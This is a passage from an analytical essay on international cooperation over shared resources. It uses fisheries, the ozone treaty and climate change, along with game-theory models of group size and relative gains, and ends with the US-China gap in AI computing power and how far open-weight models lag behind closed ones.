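Catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39 percent since 2010. But in these years the fleets together caught less than their governments had allowed, or barely more. The overfishing happened because ministries openly announced quotas that added up to too much. ICES gives little weight to catch figures from before 2000 because it suspects heavy underreporting, so reporting may well have improved while the agreement on shares broke down. In Fearon's terms, this is a failure of bargaining more than of enforcement.

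In September 2025 ICES estimated that the mackerel stock had dropped below the critical level, under which it may not produce enough young. It advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70 percent less than its previous advice. WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic* reports that the EU asked NEAFC to adopt a limit in line with this advice, and most members refused. At the same meeting, members also failed to agree on how to divide up blue whiting, according to Saving Seafood (2025).

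A month later, four of the six coastal parties (the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom) made their own deal, building on an earlier three-party one (IceNews, *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK*, 2024). Their *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets a total of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, 71 percent above the scientific advice. The four took 79.45 percent of it, about 237,600 tonnes, which was already more than scientists had recommended for everyone combined. The total could hold only if the EU, Greenland and Russia shared the remaining 61,400 tonnes or so, but Russia alone had set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes.

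The others have since put pressure on Russia. According to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026), a NEAFC measure that took effect in August 2026 caps Russia's mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and forbids other members' ships to refuel vessels that exceed the cap or take on their fish. The EU, Britain and Iceland also decided to close their ports to Russian vessels carrying mackerel above the cap, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). This pressure requires no patrol ships, but a fleet that can land its fish at home may be able to withstand it.

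*Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), a notice by Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, reports that the 2026 catch will probably be around 400,000 tonnes. That is more than twice what ICES advised, but only about half of what the fleets took in 2025. The stock is now just above the critical level, and ICES has doubled its advised catch to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. Even if the fishing states follow that advice, there is a 33 percent chance that the stock will fall below the critical level in 2028.

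In *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026), Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, says the better numbers vindicate the states that set the 2026 limit. This gives them too much credit. ICES had put the chance of the stock being below the critical level in 2027 at 50 percent with the advised catch, 57 percent with 299,010 tonnes and 65 percent with about 435,000. The fishing states took a somewhat bigger risk than the scientists recommended, and a decent number of two-year-old fish then joined the stock.

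### How are the world's stocks doing?

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) calls a stock overfished if it is below 80 percent of the size that would sustain the largest catch, according to Down To Earth's *UNOC3*. The FAO's latest count puts 37.6 percent of stocks in this category, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). Its 2025 review had put the figure at 35.5 percent, World Fishing reported. Some of the rise may come from changes in the counting, because the new report uses a different method and covers more stocks, according to MSC (2026), which runs a label for sustainable seafood.

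The sustainable share is higher by tonnage than by number of stocks, because governments tend to look after the large, valuable ones. Sustainably fished stocks supply 72.6 percent of the landings FAO assessed. An FAO official told Mongabay that weak management does more harm than illegal fishing, and the mackerel case fits that claim well.

Results differ greatly by region. In the 2025 review, more than 85 percent of stocks were sustainably fished off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada, around Australia and New Zealand, and in the Antarctic. Off north-west Africa, more than half were overfished, as Atieno reported. The Antarctic figure is surprising because the Oslo-Seattle team had put the regime for Antarctic marine life in its ineffective group. The team's cases ended around the time illegal fishing for toothfish was at its worst, and the regime's members later brought much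 of it under control.

FAO's totals mix national stocks with shared ones, so they are weak evidence about international agreements. In 2010 Sarika Cullis-Suzuki and Daniel Pauly scored 18 regional fisheries organisations, which averaged 57 percent for their rules on paper and 49 percent for their performance. They also found that about two thirds of the high-seas stocks these organisations manage were depleted or overexploited. These results are poor, but they don't show how the stocks would have fared without the organisations, which governments often set up only once a stock is in trouble.

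A 2017 study of tuna and billfish by Maite Pons and colleagues found that the tuna stocks in the worst shape tended to be valuable, long-lived ones that fleets had fished hard for decades. Enforced catch limits had the strongest link with recovery, ahead of closed seasons and minimum sizes. The first result supports the theory of malign problems, since a higher price makes overfishing more tempting. The second suggests that governments can limit overfishing despite that temptation.

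### Three fisheries that did better

The Oslo-Seattle study counted Pacific tuna among its effective regimes. Skipjack, a tuna that is mostly canned, spends much of its time inside the 200-mile zones of small island states, which for years had little control over the foreign fleets that fished for it. In 1979 these states set up a joint fisheries agency, and in 1982 several of them signed the Nauru Agreement, promising to set common licence terms instead of undercutting one another.

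Since 2007 the Nauru group, now eight countries, has set a yearly number of fishing days for large net ships, divided the days among its members and sold them to shipowners. The minimum price has been $8,000 a day for most of that time. Scarce days sell for more, so the islands profit from limiting them, and scientists consider the region's four main tuna stocks healthy. But the islands' first aim was control and income, and achieving those is not the same as limiting the catch. Skipjack also breed fast and were plentiful to begin with, which may partly explain why that stock is healthy.

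Atlantic bluefin tuna had neither advantage. It breeds late, and a single large fish can sell for thousands of dollars. In 2007 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) allowed a catch of 29,500 tonnes in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, about twice what scientists recommended. Scientists estimated that fleets actually caught about 61,000 tonnes. A review commissioned by ICCAT itself called this an "international disgrace". In 2010 Monaco proposed banning international trade in bluefin under the endangered species treaty. The proposal was voted down, but governments had seen how close the fishery was to losing its market.

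ICCAT cut the catch limit to 12,900 tonnes for 2011. By then it had also shortened the season for net ships, put observers on board and required papers tracking each fish from net to buyer. Japan bought most of the catch, so fish without papers were shut out of their main market. The stock recovered, and the limit has been above 40,000 tonnes since 2023. The recovery was partly luck, because an unusually large generation of fish hatched in 2003. The smaller population that spawns in the Gulf of Mexico has done less well.

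In the Barents Sea, Norway and Russia have managed cod jointly since the 1970s, including during the Cold War. They set aside part of the catch for other countries and split the rest equally. Cod spawn along the Norwegian coast, and many of the young grow up on the Russian side, so either country could wreck the other's fishery. Each country also lets the other's boats fish in its zone, so Russian crews can catch large cod off Norway instead of small ones at home.

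Cheating was common for a time. Norwegian officials estimated that boats caught over 100,000 tonnes of cod above the quota in 2005, much of it moved to other ships at sea and landed elsewhere in Europe. In 2007 NEAFC members began refusing landings unless the ship's home government confirmed that the fish were within quota, and by 2009 the estimated excess had fallen to about zero.

The two governments have agreed on a cod quota of 325,000 tonnes for 2027, 14 percent more than in 2026, although Norway has imposed sanctions on two Russian fishing companies (Bye, 2026, *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027*). Their joint scientific group had advised 312,667 tonnes (Institute of Marine Research, 2026, *Slight increase in advice for Northeast Arctic cod*). The quota exceeds that advice by 4 percent, compared with 71 percent for the mackerel limit. The cod have not thrived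 lately, and the 2026 quota was the lowest since 1991. The institute attributes the slow recovery to several weak generations of young fish, which no quota agreement can prevent.

### What explains the difference?

| Fishery | Main parties | Agreed shares? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barents Sea cod | Norway and Russia | Yes | Quota close to the advice |
| Western Pacific tuna | Eight island states and the fleets that pay them | Yes, in fishing days | Healthy stocks |
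| Atlantic bluefin (east) | ICCAT, with more than 50 members | Yes | Recovered once controls tightened |
| Atlantic yellowfin | ICCAT | No | Catch above the limit for 12 years |
| North-east Atlantic mackerel | Six coastal parties and Russia | Not among all of them | Close to the critical level |

Having few parties surely helps with cod, but it can't fully explain which agreements work, since more than 50 parties rescued the bluefin while seven keep overfishing mackerel. Control by coastal states doesn't fully explain it either. It made the Pacific scheme possible, but in 2024 fleets took only 14 percent of their mackerel on the high seas that NEAFC regulates, so most of the overfishing happened in waters where some government had full authority to stop it.

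Restricting market access has a better record, at least where buyers or ports can turn away particular fish. It worked for bluefin and illegally caught cod. Threatening a whole fishery's market access seems less effective. Mackerel lost its sustainability label in 2019, but the fleets still caught more than a million tonnes in each of the next four years. Sturgeon (2026) reports in *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* that European supermarkets are still pressing for a lasting solution for mackerel and herring.

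Monitoring helps only if there is a limit that someone can be caught breaking. Bluefin already had national quotas in 2007, so once inspectors and papers exposed the hidden catch, it was clear which countries had exceeded theirs. The same organisation manages yellowfin under the same voting rules, but *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026) reports that its members again failed in November 2026 to divide up the total. Without national shares, the fleets can together exceed the total without any country breaking a quota. From 2027, Britain will require cameras or similar equipment on mackerel boats in its waters, which may catch cheats but won't keep the combined national quotas within the overall limit.

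The main difference between the agreements that worked and those that struggled seems to be whether the parties accepted a division of the catch. Outside checks also seem necessary wherever fleets can hide what they take. Five fisheries are too few to prove this, and Mitchell's point about selection applies too, because parties that agreed on shares may have had an easier problem to begin with. For example, cod mostly stayed where Norway and Russia expected them, while the mackerel moved.

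### Whaling

With mackerel, the parties at least agree that they want plenty of fish to catch, whereas members of the whaling treaty no longer share a goal. Whales have done fairly well since the 1982 ban on commercial hunting. Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the humpback population that breeds off Brazil had grown from about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000, close to its size before whaling.

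This should have eased the dispute if it had been about scarcity. The treaty's scientists worked out a cautious formula for setting safe catches. The members accepted it in 1994 but have never used it to allow a commercial hunt. In 2018 Japan proposed to resume hunting and lost by 41 votes to 27. It left the treaty the next year and now hunts in its own waters. Norway hunts under an objection it lodged against the ban.

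Supporters of sustainable whaling think the ban now wastes a resource that has recovered, while opponents of all whaling think the failure is that some whaling continues.

### The agreement on subsidies

Governments also encourage overfishing with subsidies. Rashid Sumaila and colleagues estimated that the world's fishing subsidies came to about $35 billion in 2018, and that about $22 billion of this, including cheap fuel and money for new boats, increased fleets' capacity to fish. In June 2022 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted an agreement that bans subsidies for illegal or unreported fishing, for fishing overfished stocks, and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional organisation manages. A government may still subsidise fishing on an overfished stock if it has measures in place to rebuild the stock.

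The agreement took effect on 15 September 2025, after two thirds of the WTO's members had accepted it. It binds only members that have accepted it, which by then included China, the EU, Japan and the United States but not India. A country can bring a complaint against a subsidy through the WTO, so enforcement doesn't depend on fishing harder in retaliation, as it did in the two-fleet example. But the WTO's appeal body stopped hearing cases in 2019, so a government that loses can keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing.

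The 2022 agreement left out the larger question of subsidies that build up fleets because it was too contentious, and ministers again failed to settle it in 2024. India and other developing countries want room to build up their own fleets, and argue that rich countries subsidised theirs for decades. If members have not adopted comprehensive rules by September 2029, four years after the agreement took effect, it lapses unless they decide to keep it.

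## How have substitutes and side payments made hard problems easier?

Bluefin recovered partly because Japan, the main buyer, refused fish without papers, and the Pacific islands earned more once they limited the number of fishing days. Both measures changed what the parties stood to gain or lose. Governments have done the same with other malign problems by finding a cheaper alternative to the harmful activity, compensating those who lose by stopping, and penalising those who continue.

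Each of the five lake states saves 5 by not building a treatment plant. A cheap enough plant would remove the problem, and so would a trade penalty of more than 5 on any state without one. Paying each builder more than 5 would also work, but the same five states would have to fund the payments. Side payments therefore suit problems where the parties differ, so that those who gain most can pay those who lose.

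Without changes like these, a standard economic model predicts that agreements will have very few members. *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad 2024) sets out the general form. Suppose each tonne of pollution that any country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting x tonnes costs x²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 tonne. Treaty members count one another's benefits too, so three members cut 3 tonnes each and four cut 4 each. A fourth country that joins gets 3 extra tonnes of cuts from itself and 3 from the others, worth 6 in all, but its costs rise from 0.5 to 8, so it stays out. A third country just breaks even, so the treaty stops at three members. Halving the cost of cuts would still leave the limit at three, because members would agree to cut twice as much.

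Harstad points out that real treaties are often much larger. The ozone treaty has 198 parties, and it used substitutes, payments and trade limits together.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once propelled sprays, cooled refrigerators and cleaned circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. They tightened the schedule in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries stopped nearly all use by 1996. Developing countries that used small amounts of CFCs got ten more years to comply.

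The treaty also required its members to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling CFCs to them or buying goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they were meeting the treaty's limits were exempt.

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade limits gave the treaty a tipping point. In an invented example, 20 states could join, and complying with the treaty costs each member 6 more than it gains from its own cuts. Members and outsiders don't trade with each other, and each lost trading partner costs a state 1. If k of the other 19 states have joined, joining costs a state 6 + (19 − k) and staying out costs it k. A state therefore does better as a member if at least 13 others have joined, and better outside the treaty if fewer have. The trade ban has turned a collaboration problem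 into an assurance problem. If the members also pay each newcomer 4, the threshold falls to 11. The Montreal negotiators guarded against starting below the threshold by having the treaty take effect only after countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

China and India stayed out at first. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and neither saw why it should pay extra to fix damage that richer countries had done. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which covers the added cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. They promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Trade limits probably mattered more to exporters such as South Korea, which also joined in 1992.

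Governments refill the Fund every three years. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* reports that the round agreed in 2023 came to just under $1 billion, the largest ever. The Secretariat calls the smaller package adequate, although the treaty's expert panel had estimated this round's needs at $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. The large carryover suggests that money was not the only thing holding projects back, but the shortfall against the panel's estimate could still slow some countries down.

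The members have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Secretariat's count. The amount of these substances high above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, measured against the level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. The hole varies a lot from year to year. In 2025 it was among the five weakest since 1992, WMO (2026) found, and a year later it was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes the greater loss to the weather and still considers the long-term recovery on track.

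Some producers have cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, and another team later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Nobody had declared this production, but scientists could detect it in air samples. China cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen.

### Did the treaty turn a malign problem benign?

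Shortly after the Montreal meeting, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the costs and benefits for the United States. Barrett builds on its figures, as does the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

| Estimate for the United States, in billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Countries cut together under the Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

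Most of the benefit comes from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, so the totals are very rough. But a fiftieth of the benefit would still have covered the cost of acting alone, so the problem was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. It had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded in 1997 that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s looked like what each would have done voluntarily. That would mean the outcome without a treaty would have been quite good, and the treaty's early effect was quite small.

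This argument is strong for the United States and much weaker for the treaty as a whole. On the agency's own figures, cuts by other countries were worth a further $2.2 trillion to Americans. China and India had less to gain from early cuts and cheap cooling to lose, and European governments with CFC exporters at home resisted deep cuts until late in the talks. It seems more accurate to say that the problem was benign for one powerful country and fairly malign for several others, and that payments and trade limits changed the calculation for the others. (American willingness to act alone also weakened any threat to go back to using CFCs, as in a suasion problem.)

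### Did substitutes come before the rules?

If chemical companies already had good substitutes in 1987, the problem the treaty addressed was easy, and we can learn little from its success about problems without substitutes. Good substitutes did largely exist for spray cans. Propane and butane were cheap, and manufacturers had used them for years.

For refrigerators and electronics, by contrast, substitutes for CFCs were not ready. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when the threat of American regulation receded. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Chemists knew which molecules might work, but the companies had not built full-scale plants or finished the safety tests. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that most of the progress came after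 the rules. Once the 1987 limits were in place, engineers from the industries that used CFCs met on the treaty's technical panels and found that they could replace the gases faster than expected. Governments then used those findings to tighten the limits. The telephone maker Northern Telecom reported spending about $1 million to stop cleaning circuit boards with CFCs and saving about $4 million.

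A rival explanation is that DuPont backed the treaty because it expected to profit from more expensive substitutes. That may help explain why it supported international limits after 1986, but not why it had let its research lapse until regulation looked likely again. The evidence supports Parson's account for most uses of CFCs, although governments were willing to set the first limits partly because CFCs in spray cans were easy to cut. A coder should therefore have rated the problem as harder in 1986 than in 1992.

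### Sharing the seal skins

The countries that signed the fur seal treaty of 1911 had no substitute for hunting seals, but they had a better way to do it, which was to hunt on land instead of at sea. The seals bred on islands belonging to the United States, Russia and Japan, but spent much of the year at sea, where Canadian and Japanese crews shot them. Many of the dead seals sank, and many of the rest were mothers whose pups then starved on shore. Hunters on land could select young males, which the herd could spare because one bull mates with many females.

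The United States first tried force, seizing Canadian ships in the Bering Sea. In 1893 an arbitration panel in Paris ruled that the United States had no right to do so. The panel also restricted hunting at sea, but its rules bound only the Americans and the British Empire, and Japanese crews ignored them.

Under the 1911 treaty all four governments banned hunting at sea. The United States and Russia each gave 15 percent of the skins from their islands to Canada and 15 percent to Japan, and Japan gave each of the other three 10 percent of its smaller take. Suppose a herd yields skins worth 100 a year if nobody hunts at sea. If two other nations hunt the herd at sea, the country that owns the islands gets 30 from hunting on land and the other two get 10 each. If they stop and the owner gives each of them 15 percent of the skins, the owner keeps 70 and they get 15 each, so all three are better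 off.

The bargain held partly because a fixed share of the skins gave Canada and Japan a stake in the herd's growth, which a single payment would not have done. Either country would have risked that income by hunting at sea again. The members also refused to import skins taken at sea, so newcomers had few places to sell them and little reason to start hunting in the hope of a buyout. The herd on the American islands grew from perhaps 200,000 animals to well over a million by the 1940s.

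Japan withdrew from the treaty in 1941, complaining that the seals ate too many fish. A similar treaty followed in 1957 but lapsed in 1984, when the US Senate would not extend it because of opposition to any killing of seals. Sharing the catch does not compensate people who object to the hunt itself, as is also true of whaling.

### When victims have to pay or threaten

The seal dispute fits an argument in Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach's *Situation Structure and Institutional Design* (2001). When harm runs one way, as on a river, the victims cannot offer their own restraint in exchange for the other side's, so they must offer or threaten something else. Mitchell and Keilbach expect strong victims to threaten and weak ones to pay.

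In the Rhine case, the Netherlands lacked the power to coerce France, so it paid 34 percent of the cost. Germany and France paid 30 percent each, and Switzerland paid 6 percent. In the whaling case, the United States was strong and threatened to restrict whaling nations' fish exports and their access to its fishing grounds. The United States was also powerful in the seal case, but it paid after the arbitrators ruled out seizures.

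European acid rain is harder to classify. Norway and Sweden could not force Britain to cut its sulphur emissions and did not pay it to do so. British emissions still fell steeply in the 1990s, partly because of European Community rules but largely because power companies found gas cheaper than coal. Paying polluters is also politically difficult, since many governments accept the principle that polluters should pay, and victims worry that one payment will invite demands for another.

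### Tankers

A coastal state is downstream of the oil that passing tankers discharge. An unloaded tanker needs water in its hull to stay stable, and for decades crews pumped it into the empty oil tanks and later emptied the mixture into the sea. The 1954 limit on these discharges was hard to enforce, because a pilot who spotted a slick could seldom prove which ship had left it or how much oil had been in the water.

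Separate ballast tanks keep the water away from the oil. They cost money to build, took up space that could have held cargo, and earned the owner nothing, so owners probably would not have installed them without a rule requiring them. Careful handling of the dirty water could have prevented much of the same pollution for less money, but governments accepted the more expensive remedy because they could check that ships had the tanks.

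In 1977, after a run of accidents near its coasts, the United States also threatened to require such equipment on every tanker entering its ports, whatever other countries decided. The resulting treaty applies to any ship that enters a member's port, so an owner cannot avoid its rules by registering a tanker in a non-member country. As more ports applied the rules, ships that broke them became less useful. Estimates of the oil that tankers discharged in normal operation fell from about 1.1 million tonnes a year in the early 1970s to about 160,000 in 1989, although part of the drop came from shipping less oil.

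### When the remedy causes new trouble

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) puts HFC emissions in 2020 at the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and projects that they would have almost tripled by 2050 without new limits. In 2016 the parties to the ozone treaty agreed in Kigali to cut HFC use by 80 to 85 percent over the following decades. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The amendment's own ban on trade with countries that have not ratified it starts only in 2033.

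Payments can fail more directly, by encouraging the harm they are meant to reduce. Factories that make a common refrigerant also produce HFC-23, a gas that traps 14,800 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over a century. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying it. Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that these credits would cost about €4.7 billion, although destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. A factory could earn more from the credits than from the refrigerant. Lambert Schneider later found that some plants generated more HFC-23 when they could claim credits for destroying it. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. Measured emissions of HFC-23 still exceed what countries report, and in November 2026 the ozone treaty's members asked for more analysis and voluntary data.

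Harstad explains that the hope of being paid can also lead a country to bargain harder, or to send a negotiator who is reluctant to cooperate and therefore expensive to persuade. Countries can instead be compensated with concessions on another issue, but this carries a further risk when many states are involved. *All or Nothing* (Urpelainen 2009) shows that linking issues cannot leave either side worse off in a two-party negotiation, but that with many parties this protection is certain only under conditions such as a unanimity rule. Without such conditions, a majority might use a package deal to get its way at the expense of the rest.

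### Why has climate change been harder?

Sunstein compares the American estimates for Montreal with a study of the Kyoto Protocol that estimated benefits to the United States of $12 billion and costs of $325 billion. The $12 billion figure is now too low, because more recent research finds much greater damage from warming, but it helps explain why the United States led on ozone and stayed out of Kyoto. CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, whereas fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy.

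Substitutes have since become much better. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November climate talks, notes that the cost of renewable energy has fallen steeply. It puts expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their current plans, compared with more than 4°C in some projections made before the 2015 Paris Agreement. Where solar power costs less than coal, a country gains by switching even if nobody else does. There is not yet a comparably cheap low-carbon way to make most steel and cement or to fly long distances, and countries that depend on oil exports lose from every good substitute.

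Compensation on the Montreal model would also be far more expensive for climate change. The Multilateral Fund has needed roughly $5 billion since 1991. In 2024 rich countries agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035 for developing countries' climate needs, and the same decision called for $1.3 trillion a year from all sources.

Trade penalties are at an early stage. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, a low tariff was enough to hold a large club together when the carbon price was modest, but not when it was high. In 2026 the European Union began charging for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and some other goods. A foreign steelmaker can respond by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

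## Does a small number of actors help or hinder cooperation?

Two countries and a handful of companies develop the most capable AI systems. Many scholars have thought that small groups cooperate more easily, which would make restraining AI easier than protecting the climate. But a small number of actors can also hinder cooperation, because two rivals have more reason to worry about which of them gains more.

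### The case for small groups

The best-known argument that small numbers help comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each member of a small group gets a larger share of any common benefit, so it has more reason to pay for it. Each of the five lake states would get back only half of what a treatment plant costs, so none of them builds one. If only two states shared the lake, each would get a benefit of 12.5 from a plant that costs 10, and each would build one without a treaty.

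The argument from group size holds only if each member's share of the benefit shrinks as members are added. A thicker ozone layer protects Danes just as well when it also protects Brazilians, so Denmark's benefit from its own cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals doesn't shrink as more countries join. For such problems, the number of countries matters mainly for whether they keep an agreement.

The political scientist Kenneth Oye argued in 1985 that larger groups find it harder to identify common interests, to notice cheating and to punish it. If each member has a 95 percent chance of keeping an agreement, two members will both keep it about 90 percent of the time, but 20 members will all keep it only 36 percent of the time. When one of two states cheats, the other can punish it by ceasing to cooperate, which hurts only the cheater. In a group of 20, doing the same would also hurt 18 innocent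 members, and each member would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

The evidence partly supports Oye's argument. Mitchell's comparison of the ozone and wildlife treaties fits it, since a few factories are easier to police than millions of smugglers. In their summary, Poirier and Hoffman also linked larger negotiations to weaker treaties. Yet the number of parties can't fully explain which fisheries agreements worked. It may help to count the actors whose conduct matters rather than the parties, because nearly every country has joined the ozone treaty but only a few companies made CFCs.

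### Why large gains can mean small treaties

No outside authority can enforce a treaty between states, so every member has to find it worthwhile to stay. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two models based on this condition. In both, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. The paper also finds that a treaty can attract many members only when full cooperation would bring little gain.

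In a hypothetical example, each of 20 countries can make one cut in pollution, which costs that country 10 and benefits every country equally, including itself. Treaty members make their cuts only if the combined benefit of each cut to all members is more than 10.

| Benefit of one cut to each country | Stable membership | Total gain if all 20 cut | Total gain under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
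| 0.6 | 17 | 40 | 34 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 280 | 126 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,400 | 210 |

In the top row, 17 members together gain 10.2 from each cut, barely more than it costs. If one leaves, the other 16 gain only 9.6 and stop cutting, so every member has a reason to stay. In the bottom row, three members together gain 12 from each cut and will keep cutting without anyone else. A fourth country can therefore stay out, save 10 and still benefit from their cuts. The treaty stays small because its members have so much to gain that they can't credibly threaten to stop.

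This result is less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because a treaty with three members could include most of the actors that matter. Trade limits and payments can also make a larger treaty stable, as they did for the ozone treaty.

Larger groups also have an advantage in some models. Harstad calculates how likely members must be to detect cheating for everyone to comply, assuming that cooperation ends for good once they detect it. Suppose each member promises 2 units of effort beyond what it would do alone, values each unit anyone provides at 1, and values next year at 80 percent of this year. The chance of detection must then be at least 25 percent with three members but only about 4 percent with nine, because a cheater would lose the help of eight others instead of two. The advantage disappears if larger groups promise proportionately more. It also depends on eight countries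 abandoning a useful treaty over one violation, and Barrett's second model rules out threats that members would rather renegotiate than carry out.

### Relative gains between two rivals

So far, every country has cared only about its own gains. Joseph Grieco, a realist, argued in 1988 that states also care about falling behind. Hasenclever and colleagues trace the latest round of the debate between realists and neoliberals to his criticism of Robert Keohane. Grieco expressed the idea as a formula:

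**Value of a deal = own gain − k × (partner's gain − own gain)**

Here k measures how much a state minds its partner gaining more. Suppose a deal is worth 5 to A and 3 to B. A gains 2 more than B, so B values the deal at 3 − 2k. If k is above 1.5, this value is negative, and B turns down a deal that would have made it better off.

A could save the deal by sharing its gains. With k at 2, a payment of slightly more than 0.2 would be enough, because it both raises B's gain and narrows the gap. Relative gains are therefore most damaging when the parties can't transfer benefits or can't agree on who is ahead. If each side believes it is getting the 3, both will demand a payment and neither will offer one. That seems quite likely with a technology whose military value nobody can measure well.

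Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that the problem is worst between two states and fades quickly as more are added. Suppose B compares its gain with the average gain of all its rivals, and that only A and B take part in the deal. With k still at 2, the deal looks like this to B:

| Number of states | Average gain of B's rivals | B's gain minus that average | Value of the deal to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −2 | −1 |
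| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Adding a third state is enough to make the deal attractive to B, because B loses ground to A but gains ground on the third state. Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less, even between two states, if the problem was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

In the table, B worries equally about all its rivals. If B fears only A, it will ignore the third state and refuse the deal as before. Snidal accepted that relative gains could still influence who cooperates with whom when a few states matter most. AI fits this case fairly well, since American officials worry much more about China's progress than about France's.

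### When does falling behind matter?

Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, argued that a state minds its partner gaining more because the partner might later use the advantage to attack it. If using force would harm the attacker more than it would gain, a state needs to care only about its own gains.

Suppose A could fight B for territory worth 40, at a cost to A of 12. A has a 25 percent chance of winning, so it would win 10 on average, less than the cost, and it does not attack. The uneven deal would raise A's chance to 35 percent and its average winnings to 14, so A would attack. B is then right to refuse the deal, even though the deal itself would give B a gain of 3. But if fighting cost A 30, A would not attack with or without the deal, and B could safely accept.

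Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China extremely destructive for both, which by Powell's reasoning should leave room for deals that benefit one side more than the other. An AI lead would reduce that room if it made using force less dangerous for the leader, for example by letting it disable the other side's weapons through cyberattacks, but nobody knows whether it could. Some analysts already compare the two countries in roughly these terms. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) suggests that the American advantage in computing power could let the United States field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

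### How many actors are at the frontier?

The two state actors in frontier AI are the United States and China. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the ratio at about seven.

Satellite images also show the gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, with a margin of error from 36,000 to 141,000. That makes the site one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The wide margin suggests that outsiders can find a site like this more easily than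 they can measure its capacity.

Among firms, Wang names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as leading American labs and puts their lead over Chinese labs at six to nine months. The number of firms grows quickly if it includes those slightly behind. In a September ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed, meaning that their owners do not release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The next four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

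Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures each open model's lag by how long ago a public closed model first reached the same score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison for hacking skills alone.

| What is compared | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot | 93 days |
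| Overall score (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Length of tasks a model can complete (Mozilla) | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |
| Cyber capability (Barry) | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 6 to 7 months |

These lags are between publicly available models. As Raschka notes, the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be longer.

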